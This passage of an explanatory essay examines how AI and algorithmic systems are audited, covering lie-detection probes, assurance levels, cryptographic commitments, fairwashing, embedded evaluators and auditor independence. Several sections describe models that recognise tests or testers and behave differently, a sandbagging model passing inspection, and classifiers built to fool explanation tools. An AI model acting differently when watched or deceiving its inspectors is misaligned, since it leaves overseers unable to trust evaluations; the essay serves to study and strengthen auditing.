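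A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If ten replies in 10,000 are lies, it would catch nine and also flag about 500 honest replies.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something after the user states a harmful intent. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. On one unfamiliar kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training transcripts often made results on unfamiliar kinds slightly worse, and more access did too for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. An inspector rarely knows in advance what kind of lie a model might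 tell, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how the probes would perform in a real audit.

### From small models to real audits

The classifiers in the tests of fairness gaps and falsified answers had only five inputs and learned from artificial data. They were small enough for Goyal and colleagues to train more than a thousand and measure each one's true behaviour, which would be impossible with frontier models. But someone auditing a bank has one model, whose true fairness gap is unknown, and no collection of similar models for training a probe. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what an inspector could learn from each level of access than about how well a real audit would go.

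The failure to detect falsified labels should apply to any system that returns only yes or no, whatever its size, if the inspector cannot otherwise predict the answer. It does not apply to a chatbot in the same way, since a long reply to the wrong question would usually be obvious. The findings that extra access added little are less certain, because a better probe might have extracted more information from the same layers. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as the minimum achievable with each set of resources.

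The study also leaves out several kinds of access. The probes could not train the target model further, which was the most effective method in the sandbagging game, and they had no documents, training records or staff to question. None of the three experiments could have exposed the missing defaults in the loan-screening example, because that error was in the bank's record-keeping. A regulator could reasonably decide from the study to ask for more queries instead of weights when measuring approval rates, but the study does not show that auditors can do without the records behind a model.

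### People, time and levels of assurance

Good access is of little use without time to use it, as the sandbagging team and the investigators at OpenAI both found. Access to staff also matters, because the people involved in a company's decisions can explain how it made them, while written policies show only how it was supposed to.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that tie confidence in an audit's conclusion to how much time and access the auditors had.

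| Level | Time | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; key staff | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
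| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything and interview anyone relevant | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspection of hardware; several independent teams; surprise visits | Very little, even if the company is actively trying to deceive them |

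An auditor at level 1 accepts most of what the company says without checking it. She might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 she repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model she examined is the one the public is using. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

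Readers can use the levels to see quickly how much an audit could have missed, but the levels combine things, such as time and access to internal information, that do not always go together. The investigators at OpenAI had less time than level 1 calls for, yet they read internal transcripts that a level 1 auditor might never see. The levels also include little guidance on how many queries or how much computing power auditors should have, which mattered more than access in the test of fairness gaps.

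A high level also does not guarantee that the auditors' methods work. Level 2 auditors are supposed to use a model's internals to look for sandbagging, but the inspectors in the sandbagging game had complete access to the internals and still recommended a sandbagger for deployment. An audit's level is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the confidence its conclusion can deserve. Someone could test whether auditors come close to that limit by giving them a model with a planted fault as part of their ordinary work and seeing whether they report it.

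## What does opening a system cost, and can it be checked without publishing everything?

Operators who keep a system closed usually fear that people will game a rule once they know it, competitors will learn trade secrets, personal data will leak, someone will copy the model, or the model will spread dangerous knowledge. These risks come from different parts of a system, so a good reason to withhold one part may not justify withholding another.

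### Gaming a published rule

A tax authority that published its warning signs of fraud would help cheats avoid them. Something similar happened in Colombia, where the government used a door-to-door survey to score households from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined records covering about 18 million people. After municipal officials learned the formula, some time after July 1997, unusually many families began to score 47 or just under. Household surveys that had no effect on benefits showed no such jump.

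Officials apparently did much of the cheating. In some municipalities, many families interviewed in the same month had almost identical answers, and 97% of those families scored below 47. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

However, the Colombian case is a poor argument for keeping the formula secret from the public. The government had given it to the people who recorded the answers, and local politicians could win votes by handing out benefits. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close. It was smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers, which suggests that public scrutiny restrained the cheating.

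Publishing a system's rules does more damage when people can easily fake the inputs. A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 of whom would repay a loan, and approves anyone who makes at least 40 phone calls a week. While the rule is secret, 420 people who would repay and 100 who would default qualify, so 81% of approved borrowers repay. The lender then publishes the rule, and half of the people who fell short make enough extra calls to qualify. This adds 90 borrowers who will repay and 150 who won't, and the repayment rate drops to 67%.

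Suppose the lender picks the same 520 people by instead approving anyone whose electricity company confirms a year of bills paid on time. An applicant who reads this rule cannot change last year's bills. She can qualify next year by paying on time, but then her situation has changed, and she has given the lender some evidence that she pays her debts. The lender therefore loses little by publishing the rule. The bank in the loan-screening example could also have published its default figures for each district, since no applicant could alter them, and a Hillside resident who saw them might have asked why the district had no defaults.

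Björkegren and colleagues measured the effect of gaming in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app tracked how participants used their phones and offered them money for behaving like, say, a high earner. Participants found it easier to change their outgoing calls and texts than their incoming ones, and easier to change the average length of their calls than how much the length varied. The researchers then built models that relied less on easily faked behaviour. When participants learned how the models worked, standard models performed 23% worse on average, while the new models performed about 8% worse. The rewards were at most 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10), and people might try harder to get a large loan.

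An operator can also verify the information people submit instead of hiding the rule. According to the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, the country's later poverty score checks what people report against 34 public and private databases. This makes lying harder, but the government has to collect much more personal data.

### Trade secrets and the courts

Keeping the warning signs of tax fraud secret protects honest taxpayers as well as the tax authority. But an operator can also use secrecy to avoid criticism, and courts sometimes have to decide which purpose the secrecy serves.

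Spain's government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who gets a discount on electricity bills. Rejected applicants complained to Civio, a non-profit in Madrid. BOSCO had automatically rejected one of them, a retired widow, although she was entitled to the discount even if her income was above the usual limit. Civio asked for the source code, and the government refused, citing intellectual property and security. The National Court sided with the government, but Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) points out that the government had developed the program itself.

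In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by a group that campaigns for free software, summarises the judgment. The court accepted that intellectual property and security matter, but held that the government must weigh them against the public's interest in checking the program. A mere risk of harm did not justify secrecy about a program that affects vulnerable people's rights. The code contained no applicants' personal data. The judges also thought that publication could improve security, because officials would take more care and outsiders could find flaws. The ministry had no competitors, so secrecy mainly kept its mistakes hidden. Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025.

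Private companies have a stronger claim to secrecy because they have competitors. Since January 2026 a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI has appealed and its argument may yet succeed, but a summary reveals far less to competitors than the datasets would.

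One way to test a claim of trade secrecy is to offer the operator a confidentiality order that lets an expert read the code but not share it. New York's medical examiner refused to show its DNA program to defence experts even on those terms, so fear of copying cannot fully explain the refusal.

### Personal data, copied models and dangerous knowledge

Personal data is mostly in a system's inputs, outputs and training records, so publishing the code rarely exposes it. Publishing a trained model can expose some personal data, because the model may have memorised part of its training data. Removing names from records may not protect people, since a postcode, sex and month of birth can be enough to identify someone.

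The risk of model theft comes mainly from sharing weights. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and the owner cannot get the copy back. Staff interviews and policy documents carry no such risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes theft of models and user data among the dangers auditors should examine, but auditors who hold the weights give thieves another place to steal them from.

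The spread of dangerous knowledge is a concern only for some models. A company that runs a powerful model on its own servers can block requests for help with a weapon and ban the users who send them. It can no longer do either once it publishes the weights, and users can then train the model further to remove its refusals. A bank that publishes its loan-screening model runs no comparable risk. Inspectors can also spread dangerous knowledge by describing a way round a model's safeguards, which is a reason to report it to the developer first, as the American and British institutes did with OpenAI.

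### Access for a few

Most of these drawbacks are much smaller if the operator opens the system to a few people instead of everyone. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, provides this kind of access to researchers. In February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered the platform X to give vetted researchers publicly available data related to Hungary's April election, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026). The data included how many people posts reached and how users responded to them.

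MyJoyOnline reported that Musk, whose company owns X, replied, "We are open-sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want." But a recommendation system's code does not show how many people saw a particular post. The researchers needed the data and had to go to court for it less than two months before the vote.

Inspectors can examine more sensitive material without taking it away. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a company could show some information to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets on similar terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

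A secure computing environment can do the same job remotely. The inspector sends in a test, and a protected machine runs it on the model and returns only the results. A well-built environment keeps the weights from the inspector and the test questions from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The inspector would then depend on the summary, and the AI analysts in the OpenAI investigation made mistakes that people had to catch.

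All these methods require the public to trust the inspector. Auditors can publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board or a regulator, though a company may also use redaction to hide bad news.

### Why source code may not settle the matter

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. Even experts struggle to predict a program's behavior by reading its code. A machine-learning system's code may contain only the learning method, while the decision rule comes from the data. Some systems change so often that the published version is soon out of date. A rejected applicant who has read the code still cannot tell whether the operator used it in her case.

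Randomness makes this last problem worse. The United States holds an annual lottery for about 50,000 immigration visas. According to Kroll and colleagues, its software used random numbers that nobody could reproduce. An official could therefore have rerun the draw until a favoured applicant won, and even someone with all the code and data could not have proved it.

BOSCO gives some support to the argument that outsiders don't need to see the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts how Civio exposed errors in the program in 2019. Civio won the right to see the code six years later. But an expert discovered the hidden function in New York's DNA program only by reading its code. Kroll and colleagues say that code is "often" unnecessary, which allows for such cases. They do not oppose disclosure to a court, but they want operators to create evidence that outsiders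 can check even while the rule is secret.

### How a commitment proves that everyone got the same rule

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The operator puts a file and a long random number through a public mathematical function, which returns a short code:

code = Commit(file; random number)

No one can learn anything about the file from the code, and it is practically impossible to find a different file that matches the same code. If the operator later reveals the file and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file has not changed.

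The operator also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red. Proofs about computer programs are far more complicated, but the chance of cheating successfully is similarly tiny.

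Kroll and colleagues combine the two tools. A bank could use their method as follows:

1. Before it accepts applications, the bank commits to its lending rule and publishes the code, A.
2. When Maria applies, the bank commits to her data (B) and to its decision (C). It gives her the random numbers for both, so that she can check that they match her application and the answer she received.
3. The bank gives her a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, produces the decision in C.
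4. Maria's software checks the proof. If the bank used any other rule, the check fails.
5. The next applicant gets a proof that refers to the same A. If both proofs pass, the same rule decided both cases.
6. If Maria sues, a court can order the bank to reveal the rule and use A to confirm that it is the original.

Without the proof in step 3, the bank could seal a meaningless file in the envelope. For the visa lottery, Kroll and colleagues would also fix the starting point of the random draw by combining a number from a public ceremony with one the government had committed to earlier. Officials then couldn't rerun the draw to get a different winner.

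This method would have helped with New York's DNA program. If the laboratory had committed to the version that the state commission approved, defence lawyers could have discovered that it was using a different version, though not what had changed.

### What the proofs leave open

A bad rule can pass all of these checks. Kroll and colleagues say that the property they can prove, "procedural regularity", does not guarantee good policy. The bank in the loan-screening example could have given every applicant in Riverside and Hillside a valid proof, even though its rule came from records that left out Hillside's defaults.

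An operator can also prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that changing an applicant's sex would not change their credit score. But the health-care algorithm that underestimated black patients' needs did not use race, so it would have passed a similar test for race. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination because its causes often lie in society and not in the code.

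A proof also cannot show that the inputs are true. Colombia's officials could have invented a family's answers and then proved that they had applied the formula correctly. A visa office could enter fictitious people in the lottery, which Kroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to rule out. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that a valid proof of a model's accuracy on a test set the developer already knew does not guarantee accuracy on new data.

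### How far the tools had come by 2026

By 2026, researchers were using vetted access and evaluators were working inside AI companies, but cryptographic proofs for large models were still mostly a research topic. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) explain in *ZKTorch* that general methods of proving a model's output were too inefficient for large models, while specialised methods were hard to adapt to new ones. Their system tries to solve both problems by breaking a model into basic operations and proving each with a method suited to it.

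Proving how a developer trained a model is harder, because training repeats a calculation a huge number of times. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such proofs as prototypes. One system, ZKAudit, lets a developer commit to its data and weights and prove that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data or the weights without seeing them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists an image model and a recommendation model among those ZKAudit supports. Both kinds are much smaller than a frontier language model.

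Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid proving a large language model's full training because they consider the computation prohibitive. Instead, the developer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the tests, then proves how the model performed on them. This prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the tests. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing a proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second, but those times cover only some of the model's operations and a short text of 512 tokens.

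A bank that uses a short formula or a small decision tree has much less computation to prove than a frontier AI company, so cost is a weaker excuse for not providing proof. The bank must commit to its rule before using it, though, because a commitment made today cannot prove which rule it used last year.

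## Can a company or a model mislead its inspectors?

Without a cryptographic proof, an inspector usually has to take a company's word that the system she tests is the one the public uses. A dishonest company could prepare its answers. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, even if nobody at the company wants it to. An inspector who depends on the company for money or access may go easy on it even if she isn't deceived.

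### Fair explanations of unfair models

Companies sometimes explain a complicated model by publishing a simple one that makes nearly the same decisions. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* how to abuse this practice. Fairwashing means creating a false impression that a model respects some ethical value, such as treating men and women alike. Their program, LaundryML, searches through short lists of if-then rules for ones that agree with an unfair model on most decisions but look much fairer. It found such lists for models trained on census data and on ProPublica's COMPAS data. It can also produce an innocent-looking reason for a single decision.

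An explanation can match most of a system's decisions and still hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from one district and 40% from another, with equal numbers from each, but its published explanation implies a 50% approval rate in both. The explanation only has to misdescribe one decision in ten, turning approvals into rejections in the first district and rejections into approvals in the second. The bank could truthfully say that its explanation matches 90% of its decisions, even though the explanation hides the 20-point gap. With two groups of equal size, an explanation can hide a gap of g and still match a share 1 − g/2 of decisions.

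The pattern of an explanation's mistakes can reveal that the bank is misleading its auditor. *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that compares how an explanation errs for each group. Here it would find that the explanation is too harsh on one district and too generous to the other, a pattern that is less likely in an honest simplification. But the auditor can make this comparison only if she has the model's real decisions.

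### Answers prepared for the auditor

Suppose the bank gives her a special connection for submitting test applications and answers them with a second, fairer model that it never uses for customers. The replies would be consistent with one another because a real model produced them, and she could not detect the swap however many applications she sent through that connection. Goyal, Cen and Ho's probes had a related problem, and did no better than guessing when given only a yes or a no.

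Companies have used ordinary software to mislead inspectors. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers began to uncover the fraud when they measured exhaust on the road instead of in a laboratory. Uber used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers and show those officials a fake version of the app. The New York Times exposed the program in 2017.

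The bank's auditor could do something similar. She recruits people who are about to apply for a loan, submits their details through her connection, and then waits to see what the bank tells them. To hide a 20-point gap, the bank has to change at least 10% of the answers it gives her, so 29 randomly chosen applicants would give her a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. For a 2-point gap, she would need about 300. She has to submit the details before the customer applies, because otherwise the bank could recognise the application and repeat its real decision. When she submits first, the bank must either contradict itself or give that customer the fairer decision.

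An auditor can also use her own knowledge of the right answers. A company that changes decisions to look fair usually makes some of them less accurate, so she may notice that the replies are worse than its real model would give. *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* (Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this method works. The researchers warn regulators not to rely on public datasets, since a company that has the same data can prepare replies that pass.

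### What an auditor can prove about a company that adapts

Even a company that answers honestly can switch models once the auditor has gone. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask what she can still conclude. Let H be the set of models the company might use, μ(h) the fairness gap of model h, and S the set of questions she asked. Her estimate is "manipulation-proof" to within ε if

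largest μ(h) − smallest μ(h) ≤ 2ε

where h ranges over every model in H that gives the same answers on S. The company can then change to any model that fits its earlier answers without moving the gap far from her estimate.

The number of questions needed depends on H. Suppose the law requires the bank to approve everyone above a single cut-off on a 1,000-point credit score. The auditor can find the cut-off in ten questions by halving the range each time, and she then knows the decision for every other applicant. With a flexible model, she can't infer the remaining decisions this way. If each district has 10,000 applicants and she finds no gap in approval rates among 1,000 from each, the bank could later treat the other 9,000 in any way it liked, so the true gap could be as large as 90 percentage points in either direction.

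Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing an auditor's questions works better than choosing them at random. Their experiments found that models with more capacity were harder to audit robustly. Random questions still give a good measure of the gap in outcomes between groups if the model stays the same, so the auditor's best protection is to make the company commit to its model beforehand, or to return unannounced.

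A company can also give a false explanation for a model's decision. *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for a bad reason but tells them an acceptable one. A person who hears only one explanation cannot disprove it. Two customers might be able to disprove it together if the bouncer blamed one man's trainers and let in the other wearing the same kind. However, finding such a contradiction can take a great many questions.

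All these results assume a company that is willing to lie and able to keep its staff quiet. They show the limits of what an auditor can prove from answers alone, but they don't measure how often companies cheat.

### Models that recognise their testers

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that discriminated by race on realistic records but automatically switched to a harmless rule on the artificial records that two popular explanation tools use as probes. The researchers had to build in the part that recognised a probe, whereas large language models seem to have learned to recognise tests without anyone teaching them to.

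Some AI models have said openly that they thought they were being tested. During a test for political flattery, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening", according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a study by the research programme MATS and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models. In the study, leading models distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did, though they tended to overestimate the chance that they were being tested.

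In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published a study of whether models also respond to who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. They used 280 identities in four equal groups:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
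- invented members of the American public

Claude saw each user's name, email address and job in its context, as it might in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to possibly harmful requests. None of these tasks related to the user's identity.

The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. It gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often on the dilemmas and 10 percentage points more often on the borderline requests. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both a famous name and an employer seem to matter.

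A few people had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Claude showed 14 points more suspicion towards Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models, and gave her 13 points less substantive help. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the behaviour is an accident of training.

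Zhong and colleagues then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence than they did with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The older models often mentioned in their visible reasoning that they recognised the user. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, although their behaviour still changed.

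Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, overgeneralized slightly when he told Scientific American that this recognition is "no longer visible" in newer models. Google's recent Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned the user in 63% of cases. For Claude Sonnet, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave things out. It is also possible that the newer models respond to a name without reasoning about it, in which case there would be no reasoning to hide.

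The study probably makes the effect look more widespread than it is, because Zhong and colleagues scaled up tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot. They dropped others that had not, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating. The main study also relied heavily on models' self-reports and did not test whether a model would hide a dangerous ability from someone it recognised.

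### Testing a model that may know the tester

Claude Code gives the model the email address of any user logged in to an Anthropic account, so an evaluator who works under her own name may see a slightly more careful model than the public does. But tests with invented users could miss how a model treats a real minister or chief executive. A 1.5-point shift would rarely change an inspector's conclusion, but a 25-point shift could.

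Inspectors can measure the problem by running the same test under several identities, as Transluce did. This multiplies the number of test runs and only catches differences between the identities they think to try. Detailed instructions may help with grading: three of four long marking schemes removed the gap between Askell and ordinary users, while telling the model to be objective only narrowed it.

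Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, would also sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt replied in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that random samples of real use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points hold, because records of real use show what a model does now, but only tests can show what it would do in situations that have not yet come up.

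### The offer of embedded evaluators

People who work inside a company can check it and its models more easily. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own employees. The evaluators would check that companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how companies train their models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this at once. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

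Amodei's reason was that a company's own reports cannot settle the matter, however long they are. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out this passage.

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, set out its terms in an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

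1. **Independence.** Companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. **Variety.** Each company should embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms. Companies may redact only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
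4. **Protection.** Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should survive them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what a company's senior risk staff see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The exception for customers' data protects privacy, but it also covers many of the records that would show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

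### Who pays

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. These ties are hard to reconcile with the forum's first condition. Anthropic agreed that the money for evaluation should come from a shared pool or from government, but said it was paying directly because neither source existed yet.

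Financial auditors have long worked under the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors of listed American companies from selling those companies many other services and had independent directors choose the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit.

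Researchers disagree about how much auditors' fees for non-audit services affected their independence. In *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of massaged profits at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Neither team could assign fees at random, so companies that bought more services may have differed in other ways.

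Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

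The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but 59% did. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others might recheck the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the change in pay alone. AI auditors' findings would also be harder to recheck, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe.

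METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from the companies it assesses, though Anthropic has given it free use of its models. But Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators rely on donors with ties to the AI industry, and that people move back and forth between evaluators and the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* adds that the forum's own standard for independence, AEF-1, does not cover pending job offers and cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about whether the company will invite it back. A shared pool of money would not remove that worry as long as the company decides who gets in.

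### Who chooses the questions and who may redact

Amodei's offer let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not merely unfavourable findings. Chiodo thought a company that starts by reserving the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

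For its first report under closer access, METR had staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, hold about fifteen interviews and study internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

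Access also let METR see that Anthropic had presented a figure favourably. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Internally, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but no one without inside access could have known how close the estimate was to double.

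Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wants companies to publish the evidence itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict rests on judgement that readers cannot examine. Readers can rely on a financial auditor's short opinion because auditors follow published standards. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes a compromise in which developers make specific safety claims and evaluators report publicly on whether each one is justified.

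A company can shape the result without redacting anything if it sets the scope, as OpenAI did for much of the Hugging Face investigation. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. METR may set its own priorities, but only within a single large training run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. It may also say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

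### Growing close to the staff

Chiodo also objected that evaluators who have a desk and a badge, and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei had cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but that precedent partly supports his critics. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Staff told Beim that supervisors had become too deferential to the banks.

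Personal ties can affect financial audits too. *Do School Ties Between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?* (Guan, Su and colleagues, 2016) found that Chinese auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion to a company if they had attended the same university as its executives. Companies with these ties were also more likely to have to correct their profits downwards later. But a long relationship between an audit firm and its client does not always make audits worse. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality accounts in the first few years of an audit firm's work for a client, and no decline after nine years or more. New auditors may not know the business well enough to spot what is wrong.

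AI evaluators face the same trade-off. Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Auditors who talked to staff every day would almost certainly get to know them. Some protection is possible. American law makes the partner in charge of an audit step down after five years, and colleagues who never visit the company could review an evaluator's drafts. Having several organisations at each company, as the forum demands, would also help if they do not all come from the same social circle.

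That last condition may be hard to meet. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. But few people know enough about frontier models to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked with one another.

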